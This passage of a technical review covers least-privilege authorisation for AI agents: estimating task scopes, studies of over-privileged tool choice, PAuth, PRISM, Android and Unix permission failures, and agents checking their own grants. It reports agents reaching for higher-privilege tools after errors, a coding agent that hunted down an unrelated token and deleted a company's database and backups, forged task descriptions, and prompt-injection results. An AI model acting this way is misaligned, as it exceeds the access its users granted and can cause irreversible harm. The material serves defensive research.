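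They tested two ways to make the comparison. In the first, a language model writes a description of the ideal tool for the task, and the issuer finds the available tool whose description is closest in meaning. The issuer approves the request if the agent asked for that tool and the similarity is high enough. This method can handle only one tool per task. In the second, a language model reads the prompt and the description of one requested tool, and answers whether the tool suits the task.

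To test both, El Helou and colleagues collected 352 tools from 12 public MCP servers. They had GPT-4o write tasks that needed one, two or three of these tools without asking for them directly. They then simulated requests for the right tools and for wrong ones. Most of the wrong tools came from the same server as the right tool.

On tasks that needed one tool, the similarity method approved only 55% of the valid requests. The table gives results for the second method, with GPT-4o as the judge.

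| Tools needed | Share of approved tools that the task needed | Share of needed tools that the issuer approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 99% |
| 2 | 89% | 82% |
| 3 | 81% | 57% |

The last figure is worse than it looks, because the model judges each tool separately and the task needs all three. If the errors were independent, only about 19% of three-tool tasks would receive every tool they needed (0.57 × 0.57 × 0.57), and about 81% would be under-scoped. El Helou and colleagues report a similar under-scoping rate of 78% for these tasks.

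Wording made a large difference. On a second collection of three-tool tasks, whose descriptions often listed the actions one by one, the issuer approved 86% of the needed tools. An analyst who wrote "copy each report to the archive, then delete the original" would probably get more of the needed permissions than one who wrote "clear out /reports". Newer models may miss fewer tools than GPT-4o did. But the wrong requests in the test were random, whereas an attacker would choose plausible ones.

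### Testing what a task can do without

An issuer can also learn from past tasks. Companies often derive roles from records of which permissions people have used, but a frequently used permission isn't always a necessary one. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, instead remove tools from an agent in a sandbox, a test environment that they can reset, and see whether it can still finish the task. They define a tool's necessity for a task as a difference between two probabilities, with the other tools held fixed:

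necessity = P(success with the tool) − P(success without it)

One task was to find a failed software release in the deployment logs and file a bug report. With all 47 tools, the agent succeeded in 93% of runs. It succeeded in only 5% without the tool for reading cloud files and 8% without the tool for creating issues. Removing the command-line terminal made no measurable difference, even though the agent had used it in 31% of runs to search the logs. Without the terminal, it read copies of the logs in cloud storage. A role based on usage records would have included the terminal, which is far more powerful than the task requires.

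PRISM takes a set of sample tasks and tools as input and produces a small number of roles, each with a list of tools. It works in four steps:

1. It runs the tasks with different tools removed, up to 512 runs for each benchmark, and trains a model to predict success for combinations it hasn't tried.
2. It groups similar tasks into roles, and stops adding roles when another would improve success very little.
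3. It searches each role for tool lists that keep the predicted success rate high while limiting what an attacker could reach. Administrators can choose among several candidates.
4. It trains a router that reads the description of a new task and assigns a role. If the router is unsure between two roles, it grants only the tools they share and asks the user about the rest. This happened in 6.8% of sessions.

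Luo and colleagues tested PRISM on 325 tasks and 160 tools from three public benchmarks, averaging the results over four language models. Agents with full access had 45.7 tools on average and completed 79.4% of tasks. With PRISM they had 9.9 tools, a cut of 78.3%, and completed 78.2%. The 1.2-point difference wasn't statistically significant. Agents given roles that an older method derived from usage records had 21.4 tools and completed 64.2%.

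PRISM also reduced the "blast radius", the share of all high-risk tools that an attacker can reach, from 100% to 15.9%. High-risk tools include those with irreversible effects and those that can send data out. Luo and colleagues calculate reach using a graph that links one tool to another if the first tool's output can serve as the second's input. They assume the attacker starts from whichever permitted tool is most useful to them. The measure ignores how much harm each tool can do, so a tool that deletes one file counts as much as one that empties a database. In a more direct test with 486 prompt-injection cases, agents with full access carried out at least one high-risk action in 58.2% of cases, compared with 6.1% for agents with PRISM's roles.

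A removal test can drop a tool the task needs if its check for success is incomplete. If the sandbox for the shared folder checked only whether the archive contained 900 copies, the agent would pass without its delete tool, and PRISM would drop the tool from the role. The roles also consist of whole tools, so a role that included deletion wouldn't restrict it to /reports. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their sandboxes return a narrower range of results than real systems do, and that roles go out of date as new kinds of task appear.

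Whether an action is necessary can also depend on the request. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, examined skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people install to extend an agent. One skill was supposed to track work sessions and graph them, but its instructions also included sending the report to an outside Telegram account. A user who asked only to see the graph didn't need that step, though another might want to share the report. SkillScope generates many possible requests for each skill and replays them without the suspect action. It also checks whether the request permits the action, and whether the modified run keeps the side effects that the request requires. A check for required side effects would detect the missing deletions in the shared folder. Of 68,312 skills, 6,590 took at least one action that a request hadn't authorised or didn't need.

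### Deriving the authorization from the task text

Scopes describe kinds of action, but a task often specifies amounts and recipients too. An agent told to send Bob $100 typically receives permission to make transfers, which would also let it send $5,000 to someone else. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PAuth, a system in which the user's task text is the authorization. Each server works out from the text which calls to expect and accepts only those.

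Suppose a user writes, "If my Citi credit card balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account." PAuth handles this as follows:

1. The user signs the text, and both banks receive it.
2. A language model at Chase translates the text into a short program. Ordinary code then extracts the part that concerns Chase, which Sharma and colleagues call a slice. It allows one transfer to the Citi card, for a quarter of the balance that Citi reports, if that balance is over $1,000.
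3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed record, called an envelope, that states how it produced the figure.
4. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies the signature, repeats the calculation and makes the payment.

If the agent asked for $301, or named another recipient, Chase would ask the user to approve that particular transfer.

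Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, 95 from an existing benchmark and five about shopping. They also made 634 calls that departed from the tasks, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 and referred them to the user. With the tasks' original wording, it completed 71 of the 100 without asking the user anything. The other 29 were vague or referred to information stored elsewhere. For example, one asked the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to "the necessary channels". PAuth completed all 100 only after the researchers added the missing details to the tasks, such as the colleague's name, her email address and the two channels.

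PAuth would handle the shared folder poorly. Its restricted programming language has no explicit loops, so the model has to write out every repetition of a step. For 900 files, it would have to write up to 2,700 calls, and the server would need the number of files in advance.

Sharma and colleagues argue that a translation error will nearly always cause an unnecessary question and almost never a breach, because a wrong rule would have to match an attacker's account number or amount by chance. This argument is persuasive for bank transfers but less so for deletions. If the server's model translated "clear out /reports" into a rule that allows deleting the files without copying them, the server would approve that deletion when an agent with the same misunderstanding attempted it.

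### When several permitted tools would work

Even a good estimate can leave an agent with several ways to do a job, some of which use far more privilege than others. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested which ones agents choose in 544 scenarios. Each scenario had a task, three standard tools and three higher-privilege tools, and any one of the tools could complete the task. In one scenario, the agent had to change an employee's manager, and could either use the normal personnel system or bypass the usual checks by writing directly to the employee database.

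The first call to each standard tool returned a temporary error, such as a failed connection, and the agent had up to five turns. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool before trying all three standard ones. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate, at 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

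Most of these choices followed an error. GPT-5.2 picked a higher-privilege tool first in five scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one standard tool and in 35 after trying two. The finding therefore reflects how agents react when a tool fails more than a preference for higher privilege. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* In their runs without errors, Qwen3-8B used a higher-privilege tool in 8.1% of scenarios.

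In another respect, the 30% figure understates the problem, because it leaves out agents that tried all three standard tools once and then switched to a higher-privilege one. Agents never needed to switch, since every standard tool would have worked on a second call. Kimi K2.5 made an over-privileged choice in 18.0% of the repeated scenarios by the original count, but it used a higher-privilege tool at some point in 87.3%.

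Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably stop it from choosing more privilege than its task needed. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, such training cut one model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training that directly targeted these choices worked better and reduced Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

### Making privilege a cost that the agent can see

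Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, which puts a price on permissions so that an agent can weigh them while it plans. The agent starts with a small baseline set of free permissions. It can borrow more for a limited time, up to the envelope its owner has set, and pays for them by the minute from a budget that refills steadily. Before it acts, it can see what each option would cost and what it is paying for unused permissions, which it can return early to save budget.

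The price depends on three things:

cost per minute = proximity × sum of (power × repetition) over the borrowed permissions

In the example, power is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for changing settings or access rights. Proximity rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, such as holding untrusted input, sensitive data and an outgoing channel at once. It is 1.5 when the agent has had one of the three and 3 when it has had two, and the issuer always refuses the third. Repetition starts at 1 and rises with each recent request.

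Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding agent repairing a failing build. The agent first borrows permission to read the code, at 1.5 units a minute. Six minutes later it has found the fault and borrows write permission too. It returns both permissions after another six minutes. The repair costs 93 units. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240.

The issuer enforces the budget, so it limits borrowing even if the agent ignores how much of the budget each permission uses. Over any period, the power of the borrowed permissions multiplied by the time the agent holds them can't exceed the starting budget plus refills and any extra the owner approves. This limits exposure but not harm, since an agent can leak a file in seconds. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend banning irreversible actions or requiring approval for each one.

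The scheme works poorly for long, repetitive jobs. With the example's settings, an agent can borrow write permission for at most 20 minutes at a time, long enough to move 240 reports. Moving the whole folder would take four loans, each a little more expensive than the last.

The proposal's figures come from an illustrative simulation, but the follow-up study tested one part of the proposal on real models. In the 544 scenarios, Parkinson and colleagues added a label to each tool's description that gave the tool's privilege type and a cost from 1 to 10. Nothing enforced the costs, and the agents had no budget. The researchers also tried an instruction to prefer the least privilege and retry failed tools, with and without the labels. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model that improved most.

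| What the agent received | Used a higher-privilege tool before trying all standard ones | Used one at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Cost labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels alone mostly delayed the choice of a higher-privilege tool. In one scenario, the agent had to publish an article. Without labels, it tried one standard tool before switching to a higher-privilege one. With labels, it tried all three standard tools before switching. With the labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, and that worked.

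Labels that gave each tool's response time instead of its privilege didn't reduce over-privileged choices on any model, so the effect didn't come from the extra text alone. Visible prices do seem to influence agents, but they work much better when the agent also knows what to do after an error. Whether a real budget would strengthen the effect or just stop more tasks remains untested.

### Manipulated task descriptions

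If the issuer bases a grant on the task description, anyone who can change the description may be able to get a broader grant. An agent under an attacker's control could claim that its task is to delete old reports when the analyst asked only for a summary. The issuer would then find that the delete scope fits the false description.

The obvious defence is to keep the agent from writing the description. El Helou and colleagues' proxy records the prompt before the agent receives it, and PAuth requires the user's signature. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for its experiments, in which a reviewed file lists the permitted actions and resources for each task and the model can't add entries. That would suit a job like emptying /reports every month, but someone has to write and review a file for each new kind of task.

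Text from outside can still enter the description. Suppose a user asks a PAuth agent to email a balance to the third address in a contacts file. Servers can't predict that address, so the agent may look it up, insert it into the task and highlight it for the user to confirm. If an attacker has edited the file, the user has to notice that the highlighted address is wrong. Sharma and colleagues assume that users review every task carefully, though people approve nearly all the permission prompts they see.

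The damage is limited if the issuer treats its estimate as one more set in the intersection, because the estimate can then only remove permissions. In the shared-folder example, the analyst can ask an agent to move the reports, but she isn't permitted to delete them herself, so no task description, however cleverly worded, could get her agent permission to delete them. At worst, the agent would receive the permissions it would have received without the estimate. An issuer loses this protection if it trusts the estimate enough to relax another limit, such as the owner's consent.

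### Weighing the two errors

Under-scoping interrupts someone's work, but over-scoping can go unnoticed for months. El Helou and colleagues prioritize avoiding over-scoping, which makes sense if a blocked agent can simply ask again. But *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) warns that users who face repeated false denials may switch off the protection or grant broader permissions. An issuer that withholds too much may therefore leave agents with more permissions than a looser rule would have.

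If an issuer isn't sure that a summarising agent needs to read an appendix, it can withhold access until the agent asks for it. For a job that is hard to split, such as moving the reports, the issuer should resolve any doubt about permissions before the work starts.

To compare methods, researchers need to measure errors and their consequences. Surapani and colleagues' review sets out that people should be able to trace each of an agent's consequential actions to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. An agent that was refused every permission would satisfy all three conditions, so an evaluation also has to count false denials, unfinished tasks and the questions that users must answer.

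None of the three methods has had a full evaluation of this kind. El Helou and colleagues measured both errors but didn't run agents with the resulting grants, so it isn't clear how many agents would have found another way to finish. Luo and colleagues ran the tasks and counted how often PRISM would ask the user, but didn't test whether users would answer correctly. Sharma and colleagues counted the tasks that would trigger a question, but they replayed correct sequences of calls, which leaves out the mistakes a working agent might make.

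Zhou and Zhang recommend that evaluations examine both what an agent did and which unauthorised effects remained possible. An agent that could have deleted every report, but happened not to, would pass a test of its behaviour alone. *Same Operation, Different Permission* adds a useful control by testing an identical operation with and without authorisation. For the shared folder, researchers could submit the same delete command twice, once when the task involves moving the reports and once when it involves summarising them. A method that blocked both would prevent every unauthorised deletion, but it would also stop the agent from moving the reports.

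## What goes wrong when a program assumes it got what it asked for

Suppose the agent in the shared folder ignores the list of permissions in the issuer's reply and starts work as if it could read, write and delete. The enforcement point will still block every deletion, which sometimes makes the mistake harmless. If the agent's whole task is to delete one old report, it gets an error, the report stays where it is, and someone has to ask for the missing permission.

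Enforcement helps less if the agent has already taken steps that only make sense together with a step that was blocked, or if it gets no error and draws a false conclusion. It doesn't help at all if the agent holds more permissions than anyone realises, because the enforcement point then allows the harmful action.

### Apps that crash when a permission is missing

Android developers often assume that their apps have every permission they asked for. Until Android 6.0 in 2015, users had to grant every permission an app listed or do without the app. Since then, apps have had to request sensitive permissions while they run, and users can refuse them or withdraw them later. If an app calls a protected function without permission, Android usually raises a SecurityException, and the app crashes unless its code handles the error.

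Kennedy, Gustafson and Chen (2013), in *Quantifying the Effects of Removing Permissions from Android Applications*, tested apps written under the old rules. For each of seven permissions, they downloaded about 100 random apps that used it, removed the permission, and ran the apps on a simulated phone with automated screen touches. Of 662 apps, 39 (5.9%) crashed because of the missing permission. Losing access to contacts crashed 20 of 96 apps, while losing the camera or microphone crashed none. The total is probably too low, because automated touches reach only part of an app's code.

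*revDroid* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2016) analysed the code of 248 popular apps without running them, looking for calls to protected functions that had neither a permission check nor an error handler. It found such calls in 70% of the apps, and they made up 46% of all the relevant calls. *DPerm* (2017), which describes another tool for analysing Android permissions, calls the 46% figure "a vast overstatement", partly because revDroid reports a fault whenever the check and the call are in separate callbacks, which are functions that Android runs in response to events such as a tap. For example, revDroid would report an app that checks for permission when a screen opens and reads the contacts when the user taps a button, even though the app may work correctly.

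The two studies also measured different things, since an app with an unguarded call may never crash in ordinary use. Fang and colleagues found unguarded calls in only 27% of 132 malware samples, and suggest that malware writers handle refusals carefully to keep the malicious parts running.

Even an app that checks its permissions can get a wrong result. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Runtime Permission Issues in Android Apps*, studied 135 developer discussions and 199 faults from 415 open-source projects, and identified 11 types of fault. One type involves a standard function for checking permissions, which always returns "granted" on versions of Android before 6.0 because users of the original system couldn't refuse permissions. But some phone makers had modified Android to let users refuse them. On those phones, an app can make the recommended check, receive "granted" and crash on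 the next line of code.

*Permission Issues in Open-source Android Apps* (2019), a study of 574 projects, found that developers correct most permission faults within days, but some faults remain for years. In most of these cases, the user's refusal still takes effect, because an app that crashes while trying to read the contacts doesn't get them. But Kennedy and colleagues point out that a crash can corrupt data if an app isn't written to handle interruptions.

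### Copies without deletions

The shared-folder agent can do more damage than a crashing app because it continues after each error. If it may write to the archive but not delete anything, it copies the first report, fails to delete the original and moves on to the second. Assuming a refused deletion takes as long as a successful one, the agent has made 720 duplicates when its grant ends at 10:00. There are now 1,620 files instead of 900, and 180 reports have no copy in the archive.

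Faster refusals would make this worse. If copying takes four seconds and the refusal is immediate, the agent can duplicate all 900 reports in an hour. An agent that stopped at the first refusal would leave only one duplicate.

The analyst may not find out straight away. If the agent's code counts successful copies, the agent will tell her that it has moved 720 reports, although every original is still in /reports. If she wanted to empty the folder because too many people could read it, those people can still read all 900 reports.

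To undo the work, someone has to delete the 720 copies, which the agent can't do because it has no delete permission in the archive. To finish the work instead, someone has to delete the 720 originals, which neither the agent nor the analyst can do. A person with the right permission could do either, but she would need to take these steps:

1. Find out which files the agent created, because the archive may already have held other reports.
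2. Compare each copy with its original, because colleagues may have edited one of them since. If someone corrected report 212 in /reports at 11:00, deleting the original would lose the correction.
3. Decide which version to keep wherever the two differ.
4. Delete the unwanted file from each pair.

Running the job again with all three verbs granted might not fix the problem. An agent that started over might overwrite the archive copies and any edits to them, or create a second copy of each report.

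Some operations can't stop halfway. *Setuid Demystified* (Chen, Wagner and Dean, 2002), a study of how Unix programs change their privileges, describes a system call that can change three of a program's identifiers at once and changes either all the ones requested or none. A file server could similarly offer a single move command that checks for delete permission before it copies anything. When the agent instead sends separate copy and delete commands, the enforcement point correctly allows the copies and refuses the deletes, which leaves 720 duplicates.

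### Missing data that looks like absent data

CloudSponge sells a tool that lets people pick names from their address books while using another company's website. After Google added tick boxes to its consent screen, CloudSponge began to see empty address books because users had approved the request without ticking the boxes for contacts. By CloudSponge's count, only about 33.5% of users ticked them.

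CloudSponge had designed its software assuming that a user would grant either every permission or none. Once it had a token, a background process tried to collect the contacts. Google's services normally return an error when a token lacks the necessary scope, so CloudSponge's software probably turned that error into an empty list. The company now checks which permissions are missing and asks for them one at a time, so some users see three consent screens.

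An agent that used a tool with this fault could tell a user that she has no contacts. She would probably notice that mistake, but an incomplete list is harder to detect. Google keeps the contacts people save separate from those it collects automatically from their email, and it requires a different permission for each list. CloudSponge notes that many people have few saved contacts. An agent with permission to read only the saved contacts might find six names and conclude that the user has never written to a supplier she emails every week.

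Auth0's *Preventing Google Social Login if Consent for a Scope is Denied* describes how users can sign up for a service with their Google account without ticking the box for calendar access. If the service's scheduling agent treated the failed calendar request as an empty calendar, it would book meetings over a user's existing appointments. Enforcing the permission would keep her calendar private but wouldn't prevent the double bookings.

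Some databases withhold data without producing an error. PostgreSQL, for example, lets administrators write rules about which rows of a table each user may see. It applies these rules as a condition on every query, so the query succeeds but the result leaves out the hidden rows.

Suppose a database of this kind lists the files in /reports. The folder holds 940 reports, but the analyst can't see 40 that concern a personnel investigation. An agent with her permissions, which this time include delete, would find 900 reports, move them all and say that the folder was empty. If the head of department then deleted the folder, she would destroy the 40 hidden reports.

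Totals are especially misleading because a sum doesn't show that rows are missing. An agent that asked for the value of all unpaid invoices would get a plausible number that was too low. PostgreSQL has a setting that makes a query fail if a rule would remove rows from its result. PostgreSQL's standard backup program uses this setting by default so that it can't produce a backup with rows missing.

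The HTTP standard lets a server hide a denial by returning "not found" instead of "forbidden" to conceal that something exists. GitHub does this for private repositories, because "forbidden" would confirm to a stranger that a repository with that name exists. Suppose a user asks an agent whether her company still has the code for an old product, and the agent's token doesn't cover the repository that holds it. The agent receives "not found" and tells her that the code is gone. The reply is the same whether a repository is missing or hidden, so the agent would have to check what its token covers to see that its conclusion was unsafe.

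Android does something similar with hardware. In the 2013 tests, when an app lost the camera or microphone permission, Android behaved as if the phone had no camera or microphone, so the app didn't crash. Kennedy and colleagues observe that this makes it harder for developers to detect the missing permission. They also found that when an app looked up a web address without the internet permission, Android 4.0.4 behaved as if there were no connection. Android 4.2.2 instead raised a SecurityException, which crashed the app but identified the cause.

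Some experimental versions of Android go further and return false data. Fang and colleagues describe systems that can replace a phone's real location with a fixed place when the user withdraws permission. This protects the user from an intrusive app, but an agent planning a delivery route would get no warning that the location was false and would use it.

### Subtasks that no worker can finish

An agent that coordinates others can pass on a false belief about its permissions. Suppose the shared-folder agent thinks it can delete reports and assigns 300 to each of three workers. It has no delete permission to give them, so, working at the same time, they would duplicate all 900 reports in 25 minutes.

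The type of token affects how early the mistake appears. With a macaroon whose restriction wrongly mentions deletion, the workers can still read and write, so they make their duplicates. Under Niyikiza's draft, a worker whose token wrongly included a delete tool couldn't read the first report, because the enforcement point would reject the whole token. The job would fail completely, but it would leave no duplicates to sort out.

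If a worker says it can't delete files, a coordinator that assumes it has delete permission may also wrongly conclude that the worker is at fault and assign the reports to another one, which will fail in the same way. The problem can stay hidden for longer if one worker does all the copying and another does all the deleting, instead of each handling a share of the files. The first would copy all 900 reports and correctly report success before the second had tried to delete anything.

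In phone apps, one component sometimes relies on a permission that another never obtained. Many apps include libraries, which are packages of code by other developers. Wang and colleagues found that library developers often expect the app to request any permission the library needs, while the app's developers may not know that it needs one. When neither side requests the permission, the library's call crashes the app. Conflicts between apps and libraries caused 29% of the 199 faults in the study.

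A library can reduce the permissions of the app that contains it. Developers can set the last version of Android on which an app should receive a permission. If the library sets such a limit and the app doesn't, the software that combines them applies the library's limit to the whole app. The app then can't obtain the permission on phones running later versions.

### Permissions that nobody knew about

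A program that holds fewer permissions than it asked for usually gets an error eventually. Extra permissions cause no errors, so they can go unnoticed until someone misuses them.

PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, discovered surplus permissions this way. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's main database and its backups in nine seconds, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when its credentials failed. It then searched unrelated files until it found a token for Railway, the company that hosted the database.

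PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The Daily WTF's *empty pockets* quotes PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, as writing that the company had no idea the token could also delete stored data, and would never have stored the token if it had known. The false assumption therefore led to a mistake well before the agent ran, when someone decided that the token was safe to keep in a file.

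Permission checks couldn't prevent the deletion because the token was valid and allowed it. A token limited to web domains would have made the agent's mistake harmless. Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that users had 48 hours to reverse a deletion made through the company's website, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data and has extended the 48-hour period to the API.

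Sometimes developers know that their program gets more access than it needs but can't avoid it. *Dealing with partial consent in Google OAuth clients* (2022) gives the example of IAP Desktop, a tool for connecting to machines in Google's cloud. It needs one Google service, but the only scope that covers that service also gives access to much of the rest of the user's cloud account.

Android can give an app more permissions than it requested because it sorts related permissions into groups. In versions 6.0 to 7.1, a user who granted an app one permission also granted every other permission in that group that the app had declared. An app that asked only to read contacts could also receive permission to change them. Android 8.0 ended this and required apps to request each permission separately. Wang and colleagues found that some apps relied on the extra permissions and crashed without them.

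Users still don't see a new prompt for each permission. Akanji, Egele and Stringhini (2026), in *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk*, examined 2,244,575 apps that had more than one version. In 381,026 of them, or 17%, a later version added a permission from a group the app already used. Tests on Android 16 confirmed that once a user has granted one permission in a group, an updated app can gain another without asking. For example, an app that reads text messages to find login codes could gain permission to send messages, and an attacker who took over the app could then text premium-rate numbers. Any of the 17% could gain permissions this way, but whether one does on a particular phone depends on what its user granted earlier. On one phone the researchers monitored for 96 days, 13 apps gained permissions this way, in 23 events.

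These apps' developers did ask for the additional permissions, but the user didn't approve them. An app can also pass its access on to other apps without its developer realising. For example, an app might read the user's contacts with her consent and store them. Its developer defines a custom permission to control which other apps can read the stored copy, but doesn't set a protection level. Android then uses the default level, "normal", and grants the permission automatically to any app that requests it.

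Akanji and colleagues found 307 pairs of apps from different developers in which one app could get sensitive data from the other through such a permission. The data included contacts, text messages, locations and medical records. They confirmed the problem on Android 16 by building small apps that read this kind of data without prompting the user. Most of the code that used this route came from libraries, not the apps' own developers.

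### Giving up privileges without checking the result

A program may also ask for fewer permissions than it has, to limit what an attacker could do by taking it over. A flaw discovered in Linux in 2000 could make such a request appear to succeed when it had failed.

The Sendmail program delivers email on Unix systems. When an ordinary user ran version 8.10.1, it needed to write to a mail queue that the user couldn't change, so it ran with the privileges of root, the account that can access everything. Before carrying out potentially dangerous instructions from the user, it called `setuid(getuid())` to give up root permanently.

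A running Unix program has three user IDs. The real ID shows who started it, the effective ID determines most access decisions, and the saved ID stores an identity that the program can switch back to. To give up root permanently, a program has to remove it from all three.

| | Real ID | Effective ID | Saved ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | user | root | root |
| After a normal call | user | user | user |
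| After the call during an attack | user | user | root |

The call changed all three IDs only if the program held a particular privilege, which root programs normally had. A bug in Linux versions up to 2.2.15 allowed a user to start sendmail without that privilege. The call then changed only the effective ID, but returned the same success code. An attacker who took control of sendmail, for instance through another bug, could then restore root from the saved ID. Sendmail didn't detect that the privilege was missing, and because it needed that privilege to give up root completely, it kept more power than it should have.

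Sendmail (2000) warned on 7 June that checking the success code was not enough. Version 8.10.2 tried to regain root immediately after giving it up, and refused to run if the attempt succeeded. The full remedy was to install Linux 2.2.16, because other programs that gave up root in the same way were also exposed.

Chen, Wagner and Dean later compared these calls on Linux, Solaris and FreeBSD, and found that `setuid` behaved differently across the three. They recommend a newer call, `setresuid`, which sets each ID explicitly. They also advise programmers to check the success code, read the IDs to confirm they changed, and test that the program can't recover the old privileges.

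A second sendmail flaw didn't depend on a bug in Linux. To reduce the risk of running as root, the developers changed version 8.12.0 to run with the privileges of a special group that could write to the mail queue. Sendmail gave up the group's privileges with a call that worked like `setuid`. But that call removed the group completely only for programs running as root, and sendmail no longer ran as root. The group therefore remained as a saved ID, and an attacker who took over the program could restore it. The damage would have been smaller than in 2000, because the group had access to the mail queue but not the whole machine.

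An agent can make the same mistake with tokens. Suppose it exchanges its read-and-write token for a read-only one before opening files from strangers, but keeps the old token in its working context. The issuer has granted what the agent asked for, but the old token still works until it expires or someone revokes it. A malicious instruction in one of the files could lead the agent to use the old token and overwrite the reports.

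## How an agent can check its permissions and respond to a shortfall

The shared-folder agent could avoid making 720 duplicates by comparing the permissions it was granted with those its plan needs before copying anything. In the pseudocode below, a minus sign removes from the first set everything that is also in the second.

```
grant     = permissions and expiry in the issuer's reply
need      = permissions the plan uses
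shortfall = need - grant
surplus   = grant - request
time_left = expiry - now - safety margin

if surplus is not empty:
    give it back, or record it and leave it unused
if shortfall is empty and the plan fits in time_left:
    run the plan
otherwise:
    do the permitted part, change the plan,
    ask for more, or stop and report
```

For the shared folder, the procedure gives these results:

| | Permissions on the 900 reports | Time |
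|---|---|---|
| Request | read, write, delete | 24 hours |
| Grant | read, write | 1 hour |
| Plan's needs | read, write, delete | 75 minutes |
| Shortfall | delete | 15 minutes |
| Surplus | none | none |

The agent should therefore not start copying. Its permission lasts 23 hours less than it requested, but only 15 minutes less than the job needs.

An agent should compare its grant with what the task needs as well as with what it requested. If the task involves deleting reports but the agent forgot to ask for delete permission, the grant could match the request and the agent would start a job it couldn't finish. If the agent only had to summarise the reports but had asked for delete permission anyway, it might stop unnecessarily when that permission was withheld. The agent still needs the request to detect permissions it didn't ask for, such as a scope that malicious software added on the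 way to the issuer.

### Working out what the plan needs

If an agent's job never changes, developers can list the permissions it needs in advance. OWASP's *Privilege Escalation via Scope Creep* (2025), guidance from a software-security organisation, recommends documenting an agent's intended actions and mapping each one to explicit scopes before deployment. An agent that plans as it works needs software that can map each tool call to the scopes it requires.

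*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a framework in which each application supplies a permission function, which takes a call and its arguments and returns the permissions the call needs. For a call that reads `/home/user/docs/report.txt`, the function returns read permission for that file. AC4A runs the function when an agent makes a call, but an agent could run the same function on every call in its plan before starting.

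The result depends on the function's accuracy. If a calendar's function reports that a call needs access to January, but the call also reads the first half of February, AC4A will check only January. In Sharma and Grossman's view, the framework's most significant practical limitation is the work of writing and maintaining these mappings.

AC4A then subtracts what the agent holds from what it needs, one kind of action at a time. Suppose an agent needs to write to reports 1 to 900 and has two write permissions, one for reports 1 to 400 and one for reports 301 to 800. Subtracting the first leaves 401 to 900, and subtracting the second leaves 801 to 900. AC4A blocks the call because those 100 reports are still not covered. Permission to read them would make no difference, because AC4A never counts permission for one kind of action towards another.

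Each application also supplies the subtraction rule, which may be cautious. If an agent needs three tags and has permission for one, a cautious rule can report all three as still missing. This is safe, but it could block an agent that has everything it needs through a separate permission for each tag.

The time estimate can be wrong too, so the agent should revise it as it works. If the first 100 files take six seconds each, the whole job will take 90 minutes instead of 75. The agent should also check the time before each copy and start only if it can finish the copy and delete the original before the grant expires.

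### Finding out what a token allows

An agent would normally read its granted permissions in the issuer's reply, although an OAuth reply can omit the scopes when they match the request. An agent that has restarted, or that received its token from another agent, may not have the reply.

OAuth has a way to ask about an existing token, called introspection. As Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, specifies, the enforcement point sends the token to the issuer, which might answer for the shared folder like this:

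```
{
  "active": true,
  "scope": "reports.read reports.write",
  "exp": 1796464800
}
```

The `exp` field gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. Both `scope` and `exp` are optional, so an issuer can comply with the standard by returning only `active`.

Introspection returns the information an agent needs, but Richer designed it for enforcement points. The issuer must require callers to authenticate, partly so that attackers can't use the service to test guessed tokens. An agent can therefore use introspection only if the issuer has given it access. The issuer may also return different scopes to different callers, so the list of scopes an agent receives can be incomplete. For a token that no longer works, the issuer should return only `"active": false`, not whether the token has expired or been revoked.

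GNAP, the OAuth alternative that always describes its grants, lets the enforcement point list the minimum rights an action requires when it checks a token with the issuer. *Grant Negotiation and Authorization Protocol Resource Server Connections* (Richer and Imbault) requires the issuer to report the token as inactive if it lacks any of them. This shows whether the token is sufficient for that action, but an agent that saw only this result couldn't tell a valid token with too few rights from an expired one.

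Kubernetes lets a program ask about its own permissions directly, through an interface called SelfSubjectAccessReview. Kubernetes' *Authorization* shows how to use it from the command line:

```
kubectl auth can-i create deployments --namespace dev
yes
kubectl auth can-i create deployments --namespace prod
no
```

A deployment is a set of running copies of a program, and a namespace is a named part of the system. The same user can create deployments in the development namespace but not in the production namespace. A related interface, SelfSubjectRulesReview, lists the actions a user can perform within a namespace. This list is useful to an agent that is still choosing a plan, while the yes-or-no query is better once it has chosen.

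A "yes" from the permission query doesn't guarantee that the request will succeed. The query doesn't run admission control, a later stage in Kubernetes that can refuse a request because of the contents of the object it would create or change.

Google Cloud's version, testIamPermissions, takes a list of permissions and returns the ones the caller has. In the example in Google Cloud's *Test permissions for custom user interfaces*, a program checks whether it can view and delete a project, and the reply lists only the permission to view. The caller needs no special role to make the request. With a query like this, the shared-folder agent could send the permissions its plan needs and see which ones were missing from the reply.

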